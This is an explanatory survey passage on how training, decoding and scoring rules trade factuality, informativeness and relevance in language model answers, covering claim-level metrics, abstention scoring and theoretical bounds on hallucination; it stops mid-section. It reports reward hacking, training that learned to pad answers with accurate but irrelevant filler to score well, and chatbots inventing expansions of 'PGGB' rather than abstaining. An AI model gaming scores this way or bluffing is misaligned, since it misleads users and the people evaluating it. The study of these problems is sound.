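# Factuality, informativeness and relevance in language model answers: how training and decoding trade one for another

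## What factuality, informativeness and relevance mean and how they are measured

People use large language models, which are computer programs that write text one fragment at a time, to answer questions of every kind. Much of an answer's value depends on three properties. Factuality means stating only what is true. Informativeness is how much correct content the answer gives. Relevance is whether that content addresses the question. Improving one of these can worsen another. A model can avoid falsehoods by saying less, which makes the answer less informative. It can also say more by including claims that may be false, or by adding true statements that don't address the question.

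Suppose three language models are asked "Who was Ada Lovelace?" The first replies only that she was an English mathematician of the nineteenth century, which is true but teaches the person who asked very little. The second writes two paragraphs, saying that her father was the poet Byron, that she published notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, that she took a degree at Cambridge and that she died at 36. Most of this is right, but Cambridge gave women no degrees in her lifetime, and a reader who doesn't know that cannot tell which statement is false. The third mentions that Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine and then describes the engine's store, mill and punched cards for two paragraphs, which are accurate but hardly mention Lovelace.

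The philosopher Paul Grice set out the same demands on human speakers in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation". Under his maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Under his maxim of quantity, they should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, and under his maxim of relation, they should be relevant. Grice also saw that these maxims can conflict. In one of his examples, somebody planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told "somewhere in the South of France". The reply is less informative than the traveller needs, and the natural explanation is that the speaker does not know the town and will not make one up. A language model that does not know the town is in a similar position, and its training does much to determine whether it gives a vague answer or invents a town.

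### How training shapes an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one of them, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the model to make a huge body of existing text as probable as possible. This favors likely continuations, which may be false or irrelevant.

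A model that has only been pretrained is poor at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prompted one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A fully trained model, Tülu 3 405B, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Developers therefore add relevance, at least in this crude sense, after pretraining.

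After training a model to predict the next token, developers train it in stages to give good answers. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on examples of questions with good answers, so that the model learns to reply instead of rambling on. Preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works on whole answers. People, or a model imitating their judgements, choose the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training makes highly scored answers more probable. The reward only approximates what developers want. When training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure, researchers call this reward hacking.

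This last stage is broadly run in one of two ways, offline or online. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities, measuring each against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO is usually offline, meaning the pairs are collected before training begins. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is online. The model in training writes a group of answers to the same question, a reward function scores them, and the group's average serves as the baseline. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training makes the first two more probable and the last two less. Because the answers always come from the model in its current state, GRPO can find ways of scoring well that a fixed set of pairs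 would not contain, so it matters a great deal what the reward function measures.

### Why truth needs a second score

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early benchmark, contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. It counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. "No comment" passes, as does a true remark about something else, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also marked each answer for informativeness, meaning whether it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question, and loosely compared truthfulness and informativeness to precision and recall.

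The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged care, was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative. The human participant was truthful on 94% of questions and both truthful and informative on 87%. Larger models in that study were generally less truthful than smaller ones but more informative. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

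These models are long out of date, but the scoring problem remains. TruthfulQA doesn't score relevance separately; it counts a true but irrelevant statement as uninformative. That works for a one-sentence answer. A two-paragraph answer can mix true and false, relevant and irrelevant statements, so a scorer has to count each kind.

### Measuring long answers

The standard approach is to split an answer into claims, each a single checkable statement, and judge them one by one against some body of evidence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, judged claims rather than whole sentences because an average ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, split each text into what they call atomic facts, and had annotators check every fact against Wikipedia. A system's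 FActScore is the average share of its facts that the source supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. This was expensive, at about four dollars a biography, so they also built an automatic version in which a language model with access to Wikipedia checks the facts.

FActScore works well for biographies, where nearly every sentence is a checkable fact. Other kinds of answer also contain advice, comparisons and examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a model that likened the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. No evidence could support this comparison, so a metric that extracts it as a claim will lower the answer's score. The paper's metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which are roughly statements that describe one event or state with enough detail about time and place to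 identify it. A search engine returns up to ten results for each claim, and a language model decides whether they support every part of it.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, came out between the two, in 2024. It extracts claims much as FActScore does, rewrites vague references so that each claim can stand alone, discards claims it classifies as not worth checking, and looks up the rest on Google. The way a metric splits text can affect the score, because one thought can count as several supported claims. Song and colleagues show SAFE splitting a remark on Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

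Calling a claim "unsupported" is also weaker than calling it false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so its scores measure what a search can confirm.

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number labeled as supported by the evidence.

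- Precision: P = S / T
- Detail level: S
- Recall at K: R = S / K, capped at 1
- F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Precision measures factuality. Used alone, it has the same flaw as TruthfulQA's truth score. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get a higher FActScore by writing fewer facts or declining to answer more often, without being any better. Detail level measures informativeness. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of answer length because invented claims also make an answer longer.

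F1@K, which comes from SAFE, combines the two. Ordinary recall would be the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes, but nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts about Ada Lovelace. Recall at K instead sets a fixed target of K supported claims. An answer that reaches the target has perfect recall, and further supported claims don't raise it. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K. This average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a perfect score on one cannot make up for a very poor score on the other.

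Choosing K means judging how many claims an answer should contain. Song and colleagues set it, for each type of question, to the median number of claims that the tested models produce. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore but sets K to the median number of *supported* claims, which is a lower target. In SAFE results that *HalluLens* (2025) reports, the same GPT-4 Turbo answers score 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of all the models, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5 because it wrote less.

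An example with K = 20 shows which kinds of answer score highly under the formula. Answer A is short and safe, B is long and partly false, and C is long and accurate, but half of it is irrelevant.

| Answer | Claims | Counted as supported | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| B | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| C | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
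| C, if irrelevant claims count as unsupported | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

B scores well above A, although it contains twelve unsupported claims and A contains only one. That ranking seems fair for someone who wants an overview and will check the details, but A should rank higher for someone looking up a drug dose. The formula does not account for this difference in readers' needs.

C scores highest, at 0.95, with 36 supported claims, but only 18 of them are relevant to the question. Counting the other 18 as unsupported lowers C's F1@20 to 0.60, the same as the score of the answer that made very few claims. A milder option is to leave irrelevant claims out of the count. If C's four unsupported claims are all relevant, 18 of the remaining 22 claims are supported, and F1@20 is 0.86. C's score can therefore vary from 0.60 to 0.95 depending on how irrelevant claims are treated, which is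 a wider range than the gap between A and B.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, call a claim that is true but does not address the question a filler claim, and point out that the usual metrics credit it like any other true claim. Padding raises the score even of an answer that has already reached the target. Adding twenty true but irrelevant claims to B raises its precision from 0.70 to 0.80 and its F1@20 from 0.82 to 0.89, although all twelve unsupported claims remain. FActScore's human annotators could label facts as irrelevant, and the published scores count those facts against the system. Automatic checking mostly dropped the distinction, which is one of several faults that appear when people use these metrics in practice.

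In training, models can learn to score well on precision and detail without answering the question. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, the answer to "Who is Leon Wildes?" described him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. It scored high on both precision and detail. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that recited the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question would also do very well on both measures, but would be useless. They conclude that precision, detail and relevance each need a separate measure.

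### Measuring short answers

Answers to questions with a single right answer can be graded without extracting claims. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct reply contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, while an incorrect reply contradicts it, even if it hedges. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A reply that names Wout Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk scored too is incorrect. Replies that say "I don't know" or suggest looking up the answer count as not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has a fourth grade, partially correct, for replies at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the question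 asks for a heating value to one decimal place.

Most of the difficulty in scoring short answers comes from deciding how to score abstentions, where a model declines to answer. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. A hallucination rate is a rate of false statements, but its denominator differs between studies. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of questions correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and abstained on 35.0%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 36% of all questions, or 56% of the questions it attempted. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions, answering 38.2% of the full set correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Of these two 2024 models, GPT-4o was more factual by accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hallucination rate.

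Wei and colleagues describe two ways to rate a model with a single score. The first is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which gives 35.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 38.4 for GPT-4o. The second gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and minus p points for an error, where whoever runs the test picks p. If p is 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right.

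Abstention can also be the right answer. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, built a multiple-choice test in which half the questions have no correct option apart from "I Don't Know/None of the above". Choosing that option counts as a success on these questions and as a miss on the answerable ones. Most benchmarks contain only answerable questions, so abstaining can at best avoid losing points.

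A clearer description reports coverage, the share of questions answered, separately from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers A out of N questions and gets E of the A wrong, its coverage is A / N and its risk is E / A. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show what information is lost when the two are merged. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first model has a hallucination rate of 0.05% and an accuracy of 4.95%, while the second has a hallucination rate of 8% and an accuracy of 72%. Neither rate shows which model is better at judging when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

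Coverage and risk were in use before chatbots, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied them to programs that recognise images. The user chooses an acceptable level of risk, and the program rejects as many images as it must to stay within it. On the ImageNet collection, the method guaranteed an error of 2%, with probability 99.9%, at a coverage of almost 60%. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the program's five best guesses. A language model can work the same way if it has a confidence estimator, which is a procedure for judging how likely a given answer or claim is to be correct. The model withholds whatever scores below a chosen threshold, and each threshold yields one pair of coverage and risk.

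### Why there is a trade-off curve

Suppose a model could include up to ten claims in an answer, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Assume that the confidences are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of claims with a confidence of 0.7 are true. The expected number of correct claims in the answer is then the sum of its claims' confidences, and the expected precision is their average. The only remaining choice is how many claims to include, starting with the one with the highest confidence.

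| Claims kept | Expected correct claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.69 |

Each extra claim adds some correct content but lowers the average. Together, the last two add half a correct claim and one and a half false ones. No row is better than another in both factuality and informativeness, and the rows form a trade-off curve of the best combinations of the two that this model can reach with this method. If each claim is replaced with a single question, the same list gives a curve of coverage against risk.

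A metric that combines the two columns scores one point on the curve highest, whether or not anyone intended it to. With the expected values in the F1@K formula, the best length is four claims when K is 3 and eight claims when K is 7, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

The example is simpler than real text. Claims in an actual answer depend on one another, so an early mistake can make later claims wrong too. Real confidences are also less reliable. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state a percentage confidence with each SimpleQA answer, higher percentages did go with more correct answers, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Measurements give some support to the downward slope. In the biographies checked by Min and colleagues, the later parts were markedly less precise than the earlier ones for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest that well-documented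 facts such as nationality and profession tend to come first, and that earlier errors lead to later ones.

Telling a model to be brief, raising its confidence threshold or rewarding caution moves it along the trade-off curve between precision and the amount of correct content. Precision rises, correct content falls, and whether that is progress depends on the user. An improvement in the stricter sense shifts the whole curve, so that the model can give more correct content at the same precision.

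The first is to give the model more knowledge. Suppose it learns the material behind the four middling claims, and their confidences rise from 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.95 each. Before, it had to stop after four claims to keep a precision of 0.95, with an expected 3.8 correct. Now it can keep eight claims at the same precision, with an expected 7.6 correct.

The other way is to judge its own knowledge better. Imagine a model with the same knowledge that cannot tell which of its claims are shaky, so it gives all ten a confidence of 0.69. This model is calibrated too, since 69% of its claims are true on average. But when it cuts its answer to five claims, it can do no better than choose them at random, and it ends up with 3.5 correct claims on average at a precision of 0.69. The shorter answer has half as many correct claims and is no more precise. A model that could tell exactly which of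 its claims were true would keep only those, 6.9 on average, at a precision of 1. The curve in the table lies between these extremes. Where a model falls between them depends on how well its confidences separate true claims from false ones, which calibration alone does not determine.

For short questions Zhang and colleagues turn this into an equation. They call the two sources of improvement answering ability and distinguishing ability, and write the risk of a trained model at coverage c as

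risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the share of wrong answers when the original model answers everything. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training has corrected, divided by the number of questions still answered. G_dis is the share of the withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model would miss 40 of 100 questions, and the trained model withholds 30. If 24 of those 30 would have been wrong, 16 errors remain among 70 answers and the risk is 23%. If the model judges better, so that 28 of the 30 would have been wrong, the risk falls to 17%. If it still withholds only 24 of the would-be errors but knows more, so that a net seven answers are corrected, the risk falls to 13%. These cases are comparable because all three have a coverage of 70%. Withholding 60 questions could have lowered the risk without any improvement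 in judgement or knowledge, so Zhang and colleagues compare methods only at matched coverage.

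## The view that some error or omission cannot be avoided

A model that lacks a fact can guess and risk stating a falsehood, or leave the fact out. On one view, no training method can remove this choice, because a model learns from a limited number of examples and some true statements will always look just like false ones to it. Two bodies of theory support this view. Statistical work on pretraining gives a minimum rate of false statements for a certain kind of model. Work on language generation in the limit, an idealised game, concerns whether a learner can avoid false statements and still cover everything that is true.

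### A minimum error rate after pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining will lead to errors even if the training data contain no false statements. They argue that a model that wrote only valid texts would in effect have to tell valid texts from invalid ones, so models will make errors wherever the two are hard to tell apart.

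A set of plausible texts consists of the valid texts V and the errors E, where an error is any text with at least one falsehood. Training texts come from a probability distribution p that never produces an error. The pretrained model is another distribution, p̂, which should be close to p. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it writes belongs to E, so the rate is measured over all texts the model writes, including abstentions.

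Now consider a yes-or-no task: is this text valid? Half of the test items come from p, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as invalid otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 then holds for every model:

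err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The ratio |V| / |E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here means a mismatch between the model and the training distribution p at a single cutoff. δ is the difference between how often the model produces a text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often p produces such a text.

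Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model wrote its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, it could predict text better by scaling all their probabilities up or down together. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, with respect to this scaling. The slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end training with a small δ.

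The proof of the theorem handles texts above and below the cutoff separately. Above the cutoff, each error that the rule wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test items, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Below the cutoff, the rule's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Twice their share of the test items equals the share of p below the cutoff, and the model writes texts from that region with a probability within δ of that share. At most |V| of those texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the model writes valid texts there with a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. The rest are errors. Adding the two regions gives the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove it in a more general form that covers answers to questions.

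For example, imagine a world of 1,000 people in which every training text states one person's birthday, and each person comes up equally often. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays, but only the names of the other 200 people. There are 364,000 possible false statements. "I don't know" counts as valid, although it never occurs in the training texts.

| What the model writes | err | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err |
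|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's birthday, with random dates for the unknown 200 | 19.9% | 10% | 0% | 19.7% |
| Only the 800 birthdays it knows | 0% | 10% | 20% | None |
| Only "I don't know" | 0% | 50% | 100% | None |

The model that guesses is calibrated, and the bound almost equals its error rate. The other two make no errors. Theorem 1 holds for them too, but δ is so large that the bound is negative. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), names both ways to avoid all errors: answering "I don't know" every time or repeating error-free training text. Neither matches the distribution of text, which is the goal of pretraining.

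So any model in this world must get some answers wrong or omit them, but the bound alone does not make error unavoidable. Without another source of information, a model can give the right date for the 800 people it knows about and, with luck, for one or so of the others. It will get the remaining birthdays wrong or leave them out, depending on how it was trained.

### Facts that appear only once

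The figure of 200 missed birthdays in the example was an assumption. Nobody can count the facts missing from a real training set, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate of their total probability. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If the 1,000-person world produces 1,600 random texts, about 200 people, or 20%, will never come up. About 320 people will come up exactly once, which is 20% of the 1,600 texts.

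Kalai and colleagues use this to bound errors on arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing some of them is no help with the rest. Let N be the number of training examples, each a question with a response, and let sr be the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by N. Let |E_c| be the number of wrong answers to question c. With a probability of at least 99%,

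err ≥ sr − 2 / min |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Corrections lower this minimum, especially for small collections. For a calibrated model at the same 20% rate, the guaranteed minimum error is about 19% when the collection has a billion items but only 8% when it has a million.

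The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the bound by treating birthdays that the training data never mention as if they were chosen after training, since training cannot depend on them. By then the model's probabilities are fixed, and on average its rule for telling valid answers from invalid ones does no better on these people than a coin toss. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate nearly equals the bound. It memorises every answer in its training data. For a question whose answer it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training texts does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns how often writers abstain on a question, which has little to do with whether the model can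 answer it correctly.

The idea of counting facts seen once comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Their example is a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. Most sentences of this form are false, and no rule identifies the true ones. Their bound had the same form but left out questions and abstentions. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this bound empirically and found that the relation between false statements, facts seen once and miscalibration holds qualitatively, but that the coefficients vary considerably with the type and size of model and with the data.

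The bound is uninformative about facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. It also does not explain invented book and article references, since authors and publishers usually mention a publication in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may be worse than a database at storing such titles. They illustrate errors of this kind with an old type of model that predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model cannot determine whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half of the time. A better model removes this error but still cannot learn a birthday that appears nowhere in the data.

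Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid error. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most K true statements and U unseen ones, any particular unseen statement is true with a probability of at most K/U, which is tiny. The probability that a model can produce a false statement is therefore at least 1 − K/U, unless every statement it can produce is in its training data.

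This is a stronger conclusion than Kalai and Vempala's, but it depends heavily on the assumption. A model that has learned to add can state a sum that nobody has written down before, and it will usually be right. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts and see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. Das and Srivastava tried a case where the assumption probably fails, using simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that could not pass as reviews rose and fell with the share that were new. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether this carries over to modern language models.

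### A generator that is valid but narrow

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game that involves no probabilities. An adversary secretly picks a language from a list of candidates that both players know. A language here is an infinite set of strings, which can be thought of as the true statements. At each step the adversary reveals a string from the language, and it must eventually reveal every one. The other player then names a string that has not yet been revealed, and is never told whether that string belongs to the language. This player wins if, from some point on, every string it names does belong.

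Suppose the candidate languages have two kinds of word: ta, tata, tatata and so on, and mo, momo, momomo and so on. Every candidate contains all the ta words. Language 1 has mo as its only other word, Language 2 has mo and momo, Language 3 has mo, momo and momomo, and the list continues forever. One further candidate, the full language, also contains all the mo words.

If the longest mo word so far has five syllables, the answer could be Language 5, any later language or the full language. More examples never show which one it is, because the longest mo word seen so far might always be the longest in the language. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying a language from examples is impossible for most infinite lists of candidates. Yet the player can easily win this game without ever being wrong, by naming a new ta word every time.

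Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player can win for every list of candidates, even an infinite one. Their method goes down the list and discards any candidate that lacks a revealed string. Among the rest, it looks for candidates that are contained in every remaining candidate above them, and names strings from the last such candidate it has reached. After a finite number of steps, the true language is one of these candidates. From then on, the method chooses either the true language or a subset of it, so every string it names is in the true language.

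But a subset may be very small. If the full language comes first in the list, followed by Languages 1, 2, 3 and so on, a player who has seen mo words of up to five syllables will work from Language 5 and never try a longer word. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the language is all the positive integers and a player can name new powers of 10 forever without a mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan saw a tension here between validity and breadth, and left open whether a player could achieve both.

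### When validity rules out breadth

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) gave a mostly negative answer to whether a generator can have both breadth and validity. They say a generator has breadth if the set of strings it could produce eventually includes every unseen string of the language. If the generator is also valid, this set must match the unseen part of the language exactly.

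The ta and mo words show why this can be impossible. The adversary starts by revealing only words from Language 1. A generator with both properties must eventually lose the ability to produce longer mo words, since they would be errors in Language 1. As soon as it does, the adversary reveals momo and continues as if the answer were Language 2. When the generator again rules out anything longer, the adversary reveals momomo, and so on. If this goes on forever, the adversary reveals the full language, but the generator has wrongly ruled out most of that language's mo words infinitely often. If the generator instead never rules out the longer words at some stage, the adversary never moves past that stage, and the generator can still make errors.

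The general theorem covers every list of candidate languages for which identification is impossible, whether the examples are drawn at random or chosen by an adversary. It originally required that one can compute whether the generator is able to produce a given string, which is true of any model that writes token by token. If such a generator had both validity and breadth, one could identify the true language by checking the generator's possible outputs against the candidates, which would contradict Gold and Angluin's results. Where identification is possible, a generator can have both properties. Later work by Charikar and Pabbaraju, and by Kalavasis and colleagues themselves, removed the computability condition for a closely related class of lists.

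Kalavasis and colleagues also considered two weaker goals. The first allows a generator to miss a finite number of valid strings. The second allows errors and omissions as long as the generator's output stays closer to the true language than to any other candidate. For the same lists, no token-by-token generator can meet either goal if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

If the player also sees negative examples, which are strings from outside the language marked as invalid, it can achieve both validity and breadth for every list of candidate languages. With the ta and mo words, the player assumes the full language until it sees an invalid mo word. Only a finite number of languages then remain possible, and the player can soon identify the right one from further examples. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback after pretraining.

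### Asking for less than full breadth

An exact match is a demanding standard, and Kleinberg and the mathematician Fan Wei proposed a graded measure in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They put the strings of the language in a fixed order, for instance by importance, and ask what share of the first n strings the player names before the adversary does, as n grows. The lower density is the smallest share that keeps recurring. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method has a lower density of zero on some lists. Kleinberg and Wei's first method guaranteed 1/8 on every list, and a later one guaranteed 1/2.

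No fixed strategy can guarantee more than half, because an adversary can claim every other string first, even against a player who knows the language. By this measure, a player who does not know the language can guarantee as much as one who does. Cai and colleagues achieved the same guarantee with a much simpler method. They also showed that a player who makes random choices can raise it to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the adversary cannot react to those choices.

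These results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because density counts everything the player ever names. Suppose that whenever a new longest mo word appears, the player tries a few longer ones and then returns to ta words. If the answer is Language 5, new longest mo words stop appearing and so do the errors, while if it is the full language, the player keeps naming valid mo words forever. The player never knows which case it is in. The guarantee also does not limit how many errors come before the last one, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to rely on a particular answer.

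A good overall share can also hide gaps. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026), Kleinberg and Wei require good coverage in every sufficiently large region, so that a generator cannot make up for neglecting one topic by covering another. If the strings lie along a line, each candidate language has an exact best value, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2 depending on the list, and one generator can reach the best value for every candidate. In two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent text, a generator that does best if one language is the true one may have to fall short of the best value if another is, so its designer has to decide which possibilities matter more.

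*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets the player make errors forever, as long as they stay below a fixed share of its turns. For any set of candidates that can be written as a numbered list, this does not improve on the guarantee of 1/2, which is already available with a finite number of errors. For larger collections, it can make generation possible where it was not before. But for every density up to 1/2, there is a collection on which no amount of error allows more breadth than that density.

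### What later training can change

The minimum error rate applies to calibrated models, but training after pretraining can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues say that models with good later training should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, whose later training reduced false statements and worsened its calibration on a multiple-choice test.

In the theorem, "calibration" means producing statements about as often as they occur in the training distribution, which is different from having confidences that match how often claims are true. A model could have the second kind without the first. Asked for a birthday missing from its training data, it would answer "I don't know", and if pressed it would give any date a confidence of 1 in 365. In the 1,000-person world, this model states only the 800 birthdays it has learned. The theorems allow such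 a model but don't show how to train one. The hard part is learning to tell the 800 from the 200, since a model that abstains too widely also withholds facts it has learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading methods push later training towards guessing instead.

A reward for factual answers can supply negative examples, but these help less with arbitrary facts than they do in the game. There the supply of negative examples never ends, and a single invalid mo word rules out infinitely many candidates, whereas a wrong birthday rules out only one date in 365 for one person. Feedback on such questions can hardly teach a model the missing facts, but it might teach the model that it tends to be wrong about the birthdays of obscure people. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest that feedback could reduce false statements while a model continues to say new things.

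The results about breadth also bear only indirectly on informativeness, which is a property of a single answer, because breadth describes the whole range of what a generator can say. A narrow generator has to abstain or make an error when somebody asks about something outside its range. But a model with little breadth could still give full answers to most of the questions people ask.

Relevance hardly enters into either framework. In the pretraining bound, a true remark about something else counts as valid when E contains only falsehoods. Cai and colleagues let the order of strings represent relevance, and prove that one generator can satisfy any finite number of such orders at once. But each order ranks the whole language, and lower density depends only on what happens in the long run. The useful answers to any one question are finite in number, so a generator could miss them all without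 lowering its density.

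## The view that scoring rules teach models to guess

Training after pretraining could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead, because the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. All three answered incorrectly, and none abstained. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

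In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare models to students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. A bluffed answer is often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Students also learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can be useful, whereas developers judge models mostly by exams.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

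Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Guessing is then the best policy, and the proof takes four steps.

1. For every question, at least one possible answer would earn the point, even if the test-taker doesn't know which.
2. The test-taker gives each possible answer some probability of being right. There are finitely many answers and at least one is right, so these probabilities add up to at least 1 and cannot all be zero.
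3. The expected score for giving an answer equals its probability of being right, so the most probable answer has an expected score above zero.
4. An abstention always scores zero, so the best guess beats it.

Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing raises the expected score however unsure the test-taker is. Suppose a model in the imaginary world of 1,000 people has learned 800 birthdays and is asked about each person once. If it abstains on the other 200, its accuracy is 80% and it makes no errors. If it picks random dates instead, it will get on average about 0.5 more questions right and more than 199 wrong. Its accuracy rises to about 80.05%, so it ranks above the model that abstains, although nearly 20% of its answers are now false. Real models usually gain more from guessing because their guesses are better than random.

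The proof does not cover questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. The Bias Benchmark for QA contains many such questions. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of an explosion, and the question is who probably planted the bomb.

### The break-even confidence

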